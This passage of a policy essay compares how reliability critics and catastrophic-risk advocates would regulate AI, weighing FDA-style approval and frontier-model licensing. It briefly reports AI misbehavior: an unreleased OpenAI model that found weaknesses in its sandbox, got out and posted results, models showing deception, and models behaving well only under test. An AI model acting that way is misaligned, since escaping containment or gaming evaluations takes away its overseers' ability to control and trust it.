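# How Reliability Critics and Catastrophic-Risk Advocates Would Regulate AI

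## The two groups and what each fears

American state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer for legislators (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026). The bills cover subjects ranging from fake images to biased hiring software. Two prominent groups want strong rules, for different reasons. Reliability critics think AI's main danger is error in systems that people trust too much. Catastrophic-risk advocates think it is mass harm from highly capable systems, either because someone misuses them or because people lose control of them.

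Reliability critics fear that AI will fail at the tasks people trust it with. For example, a hospital might install software to flag patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If the software misses a case, a nurse who sees no alert might assume the patient is fine and move on while the patient gets sicker. Catastrophic-risk advocates fear that AI will be capable enough to help people cause serious harm. Someone with modest skills might, for instance, get a general-purpose AI model to help them break into the computers that run a power grid.

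### Error and overtrust

The sepsis case has a real counterpart. Epic, which supplies records software to hospitals, sold a sepsis prediction tool that looked accurate in internal tests. In use it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts, according to *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute. One of the model's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, information that is available on a live ward only after somebody has made the diagnosis.

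Hundreds of hospitals used the tool anyway. Their decision to install it shows misplaced trust more clearly than the behavior of their nurses and doctors, who may have relied on it too heavily or started ignoring its frequent false alarms.

Overtrust means relying on a system more than its performance warrants. In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) blamed part of it on sellers who overstate what their products can do, and gave an example of a buyer that could not check the results. After a cheating scandal in English exams for foreign students in Britain, the testing company ETS used voice recognition to look for cheats. ETS classed 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid and another 39% as questionable. The Home Office, which controls visas, lacked the expertise to validate those results but began cancelling visas anyway. Experts for the two sides of the dispute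 later put the error rate between 1% and 30%.

Raji and colleagues started from a database of more than 800 incidents that journalists had helped to compile, and kept 283 from 2012 to 2021 in which the technology itself had failed. Some products were meant to do the impossible, such as inferring criminality from a face. Others were poorly designed or tested, broke down under real conditions, or never had the abilities their sellers advertised. Because the researchers kept only failures, the collection shows how AI products go wrong but not how often.

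They also complained that the policy debate took for granted that AI worked. In June 2022 they called fears of a machine too intelligent to control "extremely premature", since a system has to work at all before it can become that capable. Their dismissal of catastrophic risk has aged badly, but their point holds up for particular products. Michigan's fraud detection algorithm falsely flagged more than 20,000 people claiming unemployment benefits, and an excellent coding model elsewhere would not have helped them.

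This account of harm focuses on uses and on deployers, the hospitals, agencies and firms that use a system on patients, citizens or customers. A deployer decides what the system is for, whether to test it on its own population and what staff should do when it is wrong. The developer, who trains the model, may know little about these decisions. A company can be both developer and deployer, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT.

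### Capability in the wrong hands

In the power grid case, nothing malfunctions. A developer trains a model to be good at programming, which also makes it good at finding faults in software. The software's owner can use that skill to repair the faults, but an attacker can use it to break in.

The grid operator may never have bought the model, so rules for deployers might not apply to it. Rules for the attacker may also fail, because courts need an identifiable defendant within their jurisdiction, as Curl and Rozenshtein point out, and the attacker may be anonymous or abroad. Catastrophic-risk advocates therefore focus on the model and its developer. But a rule that acts on the model cannot easily separate harmful uses from beneficial ones. Detailed knowledge of virology, for example, could help someone make a weapon or a vaccine.

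The worry about loss of control is misalignment, meaning that a system acts against the intentions of its developer or user even though nobody is misusing it. It might behave well in testing and differently once it has more power. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deceptive behavior, but they regard it as an engineering problem. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the risk is zero, but research could find out.

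The risk of misuse is less disputed. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), even Kapoor and Narayanan grant that AI-assisted attacks will put hospitals and power grids at real risk.

### Who belongs where

The reliability critics include Narayanan and Kapoor, Raji and her coauthors, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, and the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of AI companies and the harm their products do now. The best-known catastrophic-risk advocates include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, and Stuart Russell, coauthor of a standard AI textbook. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, organized a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.

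Neither group is uniform. Marcus wants regulators to approve AI systems before release, while Narayanan and Kapoor oppose even licensing. *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process* (Shibu, 2026) reported that Geoffrey Hinton, another neural network pioneer and one of the most prominent people to warn of catastrophe, also favors an approval system, modeled on the US drug regulator's.

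Marcus doesn't fit neatly into either group. PBS News interviewed him for *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says* (2026) amid public alarm about companies losing control of their models. A week later, according to Moriarty's *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* (2026), he predicted that AI would lead to deaths and argued that industry self-policing leaves infrastructure vulnerable. Yet in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), Marcus rejected a permanent ban on AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, while allowing that a temporary pause might be necessary. The labels identify the danger a person puts first, but they don't always predict which policies that person will support.

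Among the reliability critics, Narayanan and Kapoor have the most developed theory. They call AI a "normal" technology, meaning comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed a great deal, but slowly. New AI methods can arrive quickly, but developers then have to build applications, and people and firms have to adopt them. Electricity barely showed in productivity figures for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because the gains came only when owners rebuilt their factories around it. Progress is slower where mistakes can do serious harm. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, mastered chess in a few hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because each round of learning had to be safe enough for the road.

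Narayanan and Kapoor conclude from this that people can keep control of AI with fairly familiar tools, such as audits, monitoring and automatic shut-offs. They want governments to invest in resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm, and they reject attempts to restrict powerful models to a few organizations.

The obvious objection to the theory that AI will be adopted slowly is that criminals can use it without reorganizing a business. The journalist Derek Thompson finds the theory persuasive about jobs but doubts it on safety. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) contrasts the theory with the belief that AI will soon improve itself in a runaway cycle. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that attackers can skip slow adoption. Their case on misuse rests instead on the premise that defenders with the same models can find and repair weaknesses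 first. This has some precedent, since security teams turned earlier automated bug-finding tools to their own advantage. But Kapoor and Narayanan admit that attackers had the upper hand for a while in the early internet. They also admit that governments have been poor at funding defenses, so their optimism depends on spending that has mostly not happened.

Narayanan (2026) writes in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the framework is correct "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. Thompson notes that Jack Clark, a cofounder of the AI company Anthropic, sees a 60 percent chance of recursive self-improvement by 2028. Part of the disagreement between the two groups is therefore about something that people may be able to observe within a few years.

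Capability skeptics differ from both groups. They doubt that AI is, or will soon be, as capable as its makers say, and many want less regulation. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for years, doubts that large language models will reach human-level intelligence and opposes much of what both groups propose, especially rules on research and development. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher and entrepreneur, has dismissed talk of extinction as "sensationalist", though he urged Congress in 2023 to make AI companies more transparent. Reliability critics need not share these doubts. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly.

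### What the progress of 2025 and 2026 settles

AI models became far more capable in 2025 and 2026. Coding tools, for example, went from completing a programmer's lines to writing whole programs with little supervision. Any argument for regulation that relied on AI being weak is now out of date.

How often a system fails and how much people overtrust it are separate matters. The number of harmful errors depends on how many decisions the system makes, how often it errs, and how many errors people catch. Suppose an unreliable tool makes 1,000 decisions and gets 5% wrong, but wary staff catch nine errors in ten, so five get through. A much better tool makes a million decisions and gets one in a thousand wrong, but its users have stopped checking and catch only one error in ten, so 900 get through. These figures are invented, and better models could equally well reduce the total, which depends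 as much on the users as on the model.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a Princeton study that Narayanan also worked on, adds some direct evidence. It measured reliability separately from accuracy in 15 models released over two years. The researchers ran the same task repeatedly, reworded instructions, made software tools fail on purpose, and compared each model's stated confidence with its results.

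By their measure of consistency, a model can become less reliable as it becomes more accurate. If a model succeeds in a share *p* of its attempts at a task, its consistency is (2*p* − 1)². A model that always succeeds or always fails scores 1. A model whose success rate rises from 30% to 50% drops from 0.16 to zero, because its user can no longer predict whether the next attempt will succeed.

Across the models in the study, reliability improved only a little while accuracy rose quickly. A model's stated confidence matters most for overtrust, because if a model reports 80% confidence and is right 60% of the time, a user who believes the number will check too little. The study uses two sets of test tasks and dates from February 2026, so later models may have narrowed the gap.

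Some people who expect much faster progress made a similar forecast. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor, 2025) lists points on which Kapoor and the AI 2027 forecasters agree. AI 2027 is a scenario of rapid progress to superintelligence. Both sides expected that through at least 2029, without a breakthrough to strong general intelligence, rare errors would keep AI unfit for settings that demand very high assurance.

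### Acting before harm or after it

Rules can apply before harm occurs (*ex ante*), as licensing and compulsory pre-release testing do, or after it (*ex post*), as incident reports and orders to take down content do. Liability, the duty to pay for damage, applies after harm, but the prospect of a lawsuit also makes companies more careful in advance.

Curl and Rozenshtein advise choosing between preventing harm and responding to it afterwards based on the kind of harm. Prevention is worth more when damage is fast or irreversible, as in an attack on critical infrastructure, where a court judgment two years later can't undo a power outage. But prevention requires the regulator to predict what will go wrong, which is difficult for a technology with so many uses. Responding afterwards lets lawmakers learn from real cases, but it leaves the first victims to find a lawyer and wait.

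Catastrophic-risk advocates and reliability critics do not split neatly over whether rules should apply before or after harm. Russell and two coauthors, quoted by Curl and Rozenshtein, hold that regulation should "proactively prevent harms from unsafe architectures". Narayanan and Kapoor think that rules before harm suit AI poorly because its risks are so hard to establish before deployment. But Raji and colleagues point approvingly to the US drug regulator's attention to performance in medical AI, and Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy*, attacked the idea that liability can replace regulation, because he wants both.

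A legislature can regulate both developers and deployers. An older article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, used aviation as its model. The regulator approves a new airplane before it flies, and further rules cover who may fly it, how to maintain it and where it may land. The table shows who tends to support each of the main instruments.

| Instrument | When it acts | Who tends to favor it |
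|---|---|---|
| Premarket approval | Before harm | Marcus and Hinton; both groups are split |
| Licensing of powerful models | Before | Many catastrophic-risk advocates; Narayanan and Kapoor oppose it |
| Compute thresholds (duties that start at a set amount of training computation) | Before | Mainly catastrophic-risk advocates |
| Bans on particular uses | Before | Mainly reliability critics |
| Red lines on capabilities or behavior | Before | Mainly catastrophic-risk advocates |
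| Testing for the intended task and setting | Before and during use | Mainly reliability critics |
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | Before | Mainly catastrophic-risk advocates |
| Human review of AI decisions | During use | Many reliability critics; Narayanan and Kapoor doubt it as a general rule |
| Liability | After, with some effect before | Members of both groups, often for different harms |
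| Limits on open-weight models (which anyone can download and modify) | Before | Some catastrophic-risk advocates; Narayanan and Kapoor oppose them |
| Transparency and incident reporting | Before and after | Both groups |

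## Approval before sale, on the model of drugs

A drug company in the United States cannot sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has accepted its evidence that the medicine is safe and effective. Marcus and Hinton both want a similar rule for AI. But people who ask for "an FDA for AI" mean quite different things, and the requirements for drug companies help show how their proposals differ.

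### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

Suppose the law required a chatbot that tells people whether their symptoms need a doctor to go through the same approval process as a new drug. That process would require more than the FDA's separate rules for devices, which already cover some medical software. It would also require more than a demonstration of competence in clinical tasks, which the FDA is considering for some generative AI devices, according to PYMNTS's *FDA Weighs Clinician-Style Tests for Generative AI Medical Devices* (2026).

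Drug companies first test compounds in the laboratory and on animals, and most go no further. The Hepatitis B Foundation's *The Drug Discovery, Development and Approval Process* reports that of every 5,000 compounds evaluated, five reach human trials and the FDA approves one. At this stage, the chatbot's maker would test it on thousands of old cases with known outcomes, and with actors who describe symptoms as vaguely as patients do.

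Software companies have traditionally tested whether their code runs as intended and whether an update has made anything worse. In *AI Algorithms Need FDA-Style Drug Trials*, Olaf Groth, Mark Nitzberg and Stuart Russell compare this to "checking a drug for contaminants without testing the effects of its active ingredients". Developers of large models now run many more tests, but a test on stored cases can't show what a worried person will do with a model's answer.

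The company needs the FDA's permission before giving the drug to anyone. It also needs permission to escalate human testing, according to Friends of Cancer Research, a US research and advocacy group. Under similar rules, the chatbot's maker would submit its early results and a plan to protect the first users, for example by having a nurse read each answer before the patient sees it.

Human trials have three phases. Phase 1 tests the drug on 20 to 100 healthy volunteers to find a safe dose. Phase 2 tests it on 100 to 500 patients for effectiveness and side effects. Phase 3 tests it on 1,000 to 5,000 patients to confirm the benefit and look for harm from long-term use. According to the Hepatitis B Foundation's figures, the trials take seven years in total.

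The maker of a medical chatbot could first test it on a few dozen people, with a clinician in the room, to look for plainly dangerous advice. It could then try the chatbot on a few hundred people with one kind of complaint, such as a rash. Finally, it could randomly assign several thousand people either to the chatbot or to whatever they would otherwise have used, such as a telephone nurse, and compare how the two groups fared.

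The company and the FDA agree on an end point, the result that will count as success. They may accept a surrogate end point, a quicker measure that stands in for the outcome that matters. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) gives the example of a tumor that shrinks long before anyone knows whether the patient's cancer will go into remission. For the chatbot, a natural end point would be the share of people who got the right level of care, such as an ambulance for a heart attack or a pharmacy for a cold. A score on a medical exam would be a surrogate, and perhaps a poor one, because exam questions list the symptoms that real patients forget to mention.

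Even a large trial can miss a rare harm. If the chatbot seriously harms one user in 1,000, a trial of 3,000 people has about a 5% chance of finding no cases (0.999^3,000 ≈ 0.05). Among ten million customers, the same fault would harm 10,000.

After the trials, the company files its application. According to the FDA's *The Drug Development Process*, review teams examine all the data and decide whether to approve the drug. Approval covers particular uses, which the label lists along with doses and warnings. The company may not market the drug for other uses, but doctors may prescribe it for them, which is known as off-label use. The chatbot's label might restrict it to adults with coughs or rashes and warn against using it for chest pain. Unlike a drug company, the chatbot's maker could build part of the label into the product by blocking questions about chest pain.

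Once a drug is on sale, doctors, insurers and drug companies report suspected harm, and the FDA searches health records for patterns that nobody has reported. If a drug proves too dangerous, it comes off the market. A chatbot that runs on its maker's servers would be much easier to withdraw than a drug, but the harm it does would be harder to find, because a user whom it wrongly told to stay in bed may never connect the advice with the harm that followed. The maker would have to contact users afterwards to ask what happened.

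The comparison is weakest on updates. A drug stays the same molecule for decades, while AI companies change their products weekly or even daily, as Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson stress in *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”*, a 2023 R Street Institute paper that argues against the whole idea. A regulator would have to decide which changes are big enough to need a new application. Requiring one for every change would force the chatbot's maker to leave known faults in place while it waited, but if no change required one, the approval would soon apply to a version that nobody was using.

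### Who has to prove what

Companies in the United States can sell most AI products without first proving they are safe, which leaves others to show that a product does harm. The AI Now Institute points out that this work often falls to journalists, outside researchers, whistleblowers and underfunded agencies. Even when they prove harm, the penalty may be a fine that a large company has already budgeted for.

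Premarket approval puts the burden of proof on the company, which has to pay for the evidence and cannot sell the product if that evidence is missing or unclear. Reliability critics value this because many of their cases involve products that people relied on before anyone had tested them properly. Under an approval rule, Epic would have had to show that its sepsis tool caught cases on real wards before hundreds of hospitals installed it.

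In *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence*, the legal scholars Malgieri and Pasquale (2023) propose that the law presume high-risk AI unlawful until its provider shows that it is secure, non-discriminatory, accurate, appropriate and correctable. They also want audits and lawsuits to continue, because a company can get a license by promising to meet a standard and then stop meeting it.

Malgieri and Pasquale also have a practical reason for acting before sale. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked Replika, a companion chatbot, and then ChatGPT, when many people were already using them. The two scholars think the orders were warranted but report that many users suffered emotional distress. By then the authority had to either leave in use a product it considered unlawful or take it away from people who had come to depend on it.

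The FDA has a similar difficulty with drugs. Its power is greatest before a drug goes on sale, when the company can't earn anything from it without FDA approval. The AI Now Institute finds that once a drug is on sale, the FDA has much weaker powers and a much weaker record of using them successfully.

In the United States, a presumption against AI products raises a constitutional free speech problem. Chatbots produce words, and Thierer and Chilson think that a drug-style approval process for them resembles prior restraint, in which the government blocks speech in advance instead of penalizing it afterward. Malgieri and Pasquale compare their license to a parade permit, which limits when and where people march but not what they say. They cite a 2021 case against the facial recognition company Clearview AI, in which an Illinois court applied intermediate rather than strict scrutiny to a state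 law on biometric data. The parade comparison fits facial recognition better than chatbots, because a regulator judging whether a chatbot's medical advice was correct would examine the content of its answers much more closely than a city examines a parade's banners.

### What would need approval, and from whom

Andrew Tutt, a US government lawyer writing in a personal capacity, proposed an early version of this approach in *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017). A federal agency would sort algorithms by how well people can predict and explain them, on a scale from fixed lists of instructions to systems that can improve themselves. Most software would face no scrutiny, but the makers of certain complex and dangerous algorithms would have to prove them safe and effective for an intended use and show that they had taken satisfactory measures against harmful misuse. Tutt's proposal therefore covered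 both error and misuse several years before the two groups formed around these concerns.

One of his sample standards would require a self-driving car to show with 95% confidence that it was involved in fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles, a figure based on human driving in 2012. By the usual statistical formula, a fleet would have to drive about 265 million miles without a fatal accident to show that. A regulator who wanted an answer before sale would probably have to accept simulated driving or some other substitute. The agency could also approve a system for limited use, such as cruise control on highways only, and penalize off-label use. That would be stricter than the rule for drugs, which doctors may prescribe off-label.

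Marcus would require approval based on a system's number of users. He told a Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that an AI system should undergo an FDA-style safety review before it is introduced to 100 million people. He also asked for an agency that could monitor systems after release and recall them. In his 2024 book, *Taming Silicon Valley*, he proposed approval as one of several layers of oversight. A threshold based on the number of users would exempt small experiments, but also a tool that a few hundred hospitals use on their sickest patients.

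Malgieri and Pasquale see that problem. They would start with the largest companies' most troubling practices, and they suggest that some duties could begin when a system affects more than a million people. But they add that a small start-up selling software to grade students may still do serious damage. They call their scheme licensing, but each permit would cover a particular system for a particular purpose, so it is closer to drug approval than to a license for training large models. They describe research in which machine learning found slight tremors in the mouse movements of people who, months later, searched Microsoft's Bing for information about Parkinson's disease. A regulator could license a health provider to use such a finding for early diagnosis and forbid a company to use it to discriminate against those people.

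The sharpest disagreement is about whether the underlying model needs approval or only the products built on it. *Safe before sale* (2023), from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, proposes approval for foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT, because a single flaw in one can spread into thousands of applications. It would add a separate approval for critical or high-risk uses. The proposal is modeled on the FDA's process for Class III medical devices, the riskiest kind. Drawing on 20 expert interviews and a literature review, the paper argues that foundation models are at least as complex as those devices and more novel. It also calls for companies to notify regulators of large training runs and to report near misses.

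The AI Now Institute reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It thinks FDA-style approval suits finished applications, where a regulator can check a specific claim about what the product does. Nobody can list everything people will do with a general-purpose model, so testing one for every possible harm may be impossible. For the underlying model, the institute would require at least documentation, including of the training data. It suggests that bank regulators, who watch for risks that spread through a whole system, may be a better guide for regulating such models than the FDA.

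The proposals also differ on who should decide. Tutt wants a single agency with final authority over algorithmic safety in every product, because the same algorithm might one day drive a car and fly an airplane. Thierer and Chilson reply that judging medical and policing uses requires quite different knowledge, which existing agencies have, and that an agency for all of AI would regulate the entire economy. The Ada Lovelace Institute would have existing agencies review high-risk uses in their own fields, but it thinks foundation models might need a new regulator. The AI Now Institute takes no position on whether the United States needs a new agency.

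Any of these bodies would need money. The FDA had $7.2 billion in 2024, though that also paid for its work on food and much else. The Federal Trade Commission, which has done most of the enforcement of consumer protection law against AI companies, had $430 million in 2023. Charging applicants, as the FDA does, would help, but critics and supporters of approval both fear capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it oversees. The AI Now Institute notes that the FDA has to account for its budget to the companies that pay its fees.

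### Does it work, and at what?

The AI Now Institute is sympathetic to strict regulation but doubts the analogy with drugs. It calls "an FDA for AI" a "blunt metaphor" and would rather discuss which of the FDA's powers to apply at which point between a model's training and its use.

One doubt about approving AI models this way concerns efficacy, meaning whether a product does what it is for. Congress added proof of efficacy to the FDA's drug reviews in 1962. Doctors broadly agree on what to measure for a blood pressure drug. But a general-purpose model writes letters, debugs code and answers questions about rashes, and its maker seldom promises a specific result that a regulator could check, so efficacy has no agreed meaning for such a model. A regulator could average its scores on many tasks, but a patient could learn very little from a high average about how well the model answers questions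 about rashes.

Approving one use at a time avoids the problem but opens a loophole. FDA review of a drug begins when a company wants to market it. If an AI regulator worked the same way, a company selling a medical chatbot would need years of evidence, while the maker of a general assistant could let millions of people ask it the same questions as long as it promised nothing about health. The rule might then push patients toward a product that nobody had tested for medical use. To close the loophole, a regulator would have to consider how people use a product as well as what its maker claims.

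Regulators would also have to decide whom a product should work for. Patients get both the benefits and the side effects of a drug, but when an employer buys hiring software, applicants bear its mistakes. Software that halves the employer's costs but turns away good candidates works well for the buyer, and the AI Now Institute warns against measuring efficacy mainly by profit or growth. It expects that a proper test of efficacy could threaten the existence of some AI products, because nobody has a sound method for showing that they help.

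The institute's other main point is that the FDA's role in producing information may matter as much as its power to refuse approval. Drug companies once knew little about how their products worked and had little reason to find out. Amy Kapczynski, a legal scholar who advised on the project, argues that the FDA changed this by making companies do research before they could sell. A 2007 law then required the FDA to publish the analysis behind its approvals and required companies to share some of their data. Doctors, insurers and outside researchers can use this material to reject a drug that the FDA has approved.

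A legislature could copy this part of drug regulation by requiring AI companies to test and document their systems and publish some of the results, without giving a regulator the power to block sales. That would cost less and would not delay releases. But drug companies produce the information because they can't sell without it, and an AI company that faced only a fine for poor documentation might pay it rather than comply.

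### What delay costs

The most serious objection to drug-style approval is that people die while they wait for it. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, by Thierer and Chilson, makes this objection forcefully. It responds to Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, who said the government might have companies prove advanced models safe "just like an FDA drug". The Cato Institute (2026) argues that White House reviews of such models may already amount to drug-style approval in practice.

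Thierer and Chilson's main example is beta blockers, a common treatment for high blood pressure. The FDA approved one of them, propranolol, in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, but didn't approve it for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. Thierer and Chilson cite expert estimates that delays to this and related drugs led to thousands of deaths a year. They attribute the delays to officials' incentives, because officials get blamed when an approved drug does harm but not when patients die waiting for a drug still under review. They also point out that a typical drug takes 10 to 15 years to develop, while an AI model may be obsolete in 10 to 15 months.

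Approval can greatly limit the use of AI too. RealClearHealth's *The FDA's AI Double-Talk* (2026) reports that software from Harrison.ai can identify 124 findings on chest X-rays abroad, but the FDA has authorized it for only five. Whether patients are worse off as a result depends on how accurately the software identifies the other 119, and the FDA wants evidence of that accuracy.

Tutt answers critics of the FDA with the case of thalidomide. In 1960 an American company applied to sell the sedative, which was already sold abroad. The FDA delayed approval for about a year because the company's claims didn't match the results of even cursory animal tests. During that year doctors elsewhere discovered that the drug caused birth defects. Thousands of children worldwide were born with severe disabilities, but only a handful in the United States, where the company had given out the drug as an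 experiment. The FDA's lag behind Europe counts against it in the case of beta blockers, but here it protected Americans.

Two drugs are too few to show which kind of mistake is more common. The beta-blocker argument depends on knowing, in hindsight, that beta blockers work. According to the Hepatitis B Foundation, only one in five compounds that reach human trials wins approval, even though each looked promising enough to try on people. Delaying a drug that doesn't work does patients no harm. If new AI products fail as often, making them wait does much less harm on average than the beta-blocker example suggests. Software differs from drugs, however, in that a company can often repair a faulty program after release, so an early failure may be a step toward a product that works.

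The length of the wait would also vary. Drug trials are slow partly because diseases develop slowly. The medical chatbot's maker could learn within weeks whether most users had needed a doctor, and might finish all its trials in a year. The FDA's review takes up only a year and a half of the 15 years in the Hepatitis B Foundation's timeline, and Friends of Cancer Research puts the average for the whole process at 8.5 years. Even a year is a long wait for an AI company, though, and a small one may run out of money before it ends. The Ada Lovelace Institute concedes that high compliance costs could favor large companies, and suggests lighter requirements for small companies with few users.

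Approval agencies can also become bottlenecks. The Washington Examiner's *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* criticizes the FDA for approving 46 new drugs in 2025, about as many as a decade earlier, although companies now have far more in testing. An AI regulator would face many more applicants than the FDA does unless the law exempted most products. Tutt, Malgieri and Pasquale would all at first require approval for only a small part of the market, which is probably their best answer to this objection.

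Another reply is that early rules can prevent worse ones. Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* contrasts biology, where regulators and scientists set limits as the field advanced, with nuclear power, where accidents such as Chernobyl led to rules so strict that they held back a clean source of energy. The history of drugs supports this only in part. Congress first required proof of safety in 1938, after an untested medicine containing a poison used as antifreeze killed more than 100 people. It tightened the law after thalidomide. The FDA, like the nuclear regulators, got its main powers after disasters, and most people are still glad it has them.

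The objection is strongest against approval for foundation models, because holding back the model underneath the medical chatbot delays every product that anyone might build on it, including tools that hospitals and power companies could use to find weaknesses in their own computers. Hinton and others who fear catastrophe may accept that delay, but a drug-style trial would not show whether a model is dangerous in the way they fear. It tests whether a product works well enough to sell, and a model that works very well may also be more useful to an attacker.

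## Licensing and pre-release review of the most powerful models

People who fear catastrophe mostly want a check on the model itself, whatever products it ends up in. One such check would be a frontier license, a government permit that a company would need to train or release a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time).

### Chips, training and release

Training a frontier model takes a large data center full of specialized chips, so a licensing scheme could begin there. The government could license data center operators and make them report any customer who rents more than a set amount of computing power. It could also require developers to get a license before starting a large training run. Or it could let them train models without a license and require one only to release a model outside the company.

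A license for release interferes least with research, but it comes too late for some dangers. A thief could copy a model from its developer's computers before the developer applied for a license, or the model could misbehave during testing. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, describes a case that OpenAI disclosed, in which an unreleased model had conflicting instructions about where to post the results of an experiment. One instruction named GitHub, a public site for code, but OpenAI was running the model in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the wider internet. The model spent an hour finding weaknesses in the sandbox, got out and posted the results.

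A license for training would come early enough to cover such cases, but the regulator would have much less evidence because there would be no model to test yet. It would have to judge the developer instead, based on its computer security, its plans for testing the model during training, and whether it kept its previous commitments.

To get approval for a particular use, the medical chatbot's maker would have to show how the product worked for people with coughs or rashes. Because the underlying model has no single use, its developer would have to show that nobody could do anything terrible with it to get a license. A license holder could sell to any market, but the regulator could revoke the license if it lost confidence in the company, which would stop all the company's frontier work at once.

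### Proposals for a license

At the May 2023 Senate hearing where Marcus proposed FDA-style safety reviews, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed a new agency that would license AI development above a certain level of capability and revoke the licenses of companies that broke its safety standards. Whether a system needed Marcus's review would have depended instead on how many people were going to use it.

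In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework for an AI law. An independent body would license companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. License holders would have to test their models before deployment, manage risks and report incidents. The framework therefore covered the main worries of both reliability critics and catastrophic-risk advocates.

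The Future of Life Institute and Encode Justice, a youth movement of nearly 900 people, backed a similar scheme the same year. Their open letter, *AI Licensing for a Better Future*, called for tiered licensing, with the strictest scrutiny for the most capable models. Independent evaluators would look for bias and manipulation as well as loss of control and help with weapons of mass destruction. Before deploying an advanced system, a developer would have to show that it was "ethical, fair, safe, and reliable" and that its benefits outweighed its risks.

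That is a very demanding standard for a model with no fixed use. The letter also compares the new body to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which is an odd choice because American carmakers certify their own cars and that agency mostly acts through recalls after sale.

Blumenthal and Hawley's later bill, the AI Risk Evaluation Act of September 2025, is narrower. The Department of Energy would test the most powerful models for dangers such as loss of control and use in weapons, and a developer that released one without taking part would owe at least $1 million a day. The bill requires developers only to take part before release, so a model could do badly in the tests and still go on sale. The department would also draft a plan for permanent oversight, but a later Congress would have to decide whether to require a true license.

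### How far the drug analogy stretches

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) is the most careful examination of whether drug-style approval would suit frontier models. Daniel Carpenter is a Harvard political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA's power over medicines. He and Carson Ezell call such systems "approval regulation" and see their core as mandatory tests combined with a veto.

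The veto gives even rich companies a reason to test thoroughly. Drug companies earn most from their newest products, partly because of patents, so they have to stay trusted by the regulator to get their next drugs approved. Frontier developers, whose models can be obsolete within a year or so, would have at least as much reason to keep the regulator's trust.

But the FDA's system relies on conditions that frontier AI largely lacks. A drug is a particular molecule, so the FDA can say exactly what it is regulating. A customer can train an AI model further, or connect it to software that lets it act on its own, and either change may make it more dangerous. The problem of updates would therefore extend to changes the developer never made. The regulator would also have trouble pooling evidence. Doctors can learn a lot about a drug's side effects from thousands of patients who took it, but an incident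 with one version of a model may reveal little about another.

Development is also a bigger worry with AI than with drugs. When a drug fails in trials, the company shelves it and hardly anyone would want to steal it, but a model that its developer judged too dangerous to release would be very attractive to thieves. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether approval should start with large training runs, or even with the data centers where they take place.

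The harms are deeply uncertain. Doctors know that many drugs can damage the liver, and they can measure the damage and estimate how often it will happen. An AI regulator might be able to list a harm, such as a model helping to design a pathogen, but not estimate its probability. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty. Carpenter and Ezell raise a worse possibility, that nobody has yet imagined some of the harms that matter. They point to the stress tests that regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis, which didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices. Experts who test a model for dangerous behavior can likewise miss what they don't think to look for, and training may teach a model to behave well only during tests.

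Unlike a bad reaction to a pill, which affects only the patient, harm from an AI model can reach people who never used it, including people in other countries. Strict American regulation therefore achieves less if developers can move to a country with looser rules. Carpenter and Ezell do not assume that the loosest rules will prevail, though. Europe once had weaker drug rules than the United States but moved toward the American standard over time.

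A regulator would also need to see what developers are doing. Carpenter and Ezell count more than 60,000 government bank examiners, and nothing comparable exists for AI. Even the FDA struggles to get companies to do what they promised. By 2013, companies had fulfilled 26 of their 85 commitments to run follow-up studies on drugs approved in 2008.

Carpenter and Ezell name two obstacles as the greatest. The first is the difficulty of enforcing rigorous tests and restrictions on development and deployment. The second, which they call "perhaps most important", is that approval regulation works with large samples and well-defined risks, while AI evaluation has no well-established indicators of catastrophic risk. They write that this might mean "the conditions do not yet exist" for an effective system. They add that their analysis is not an "impossibility result" and that it would be "premature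 to conclude" that nobody can overcome the obstacles.

Carpenter and Ezell would have governments learn from lighter rules first, such as registration and incident reporting. Drug regulation grew this way. A 1906 law let the federal government inspect drugs and remove them from the market, and review before sale came decades later. But the two admit that this approach has a weakness, because the most severe risks may be hard to recover from. Medicine could learn from its disasters because each one left most people unharmed. Catastrophic-risk advocates fear an accident that would harm most people, so they have little reason to wait for the evidence that would make approval work well.

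### Who would obey

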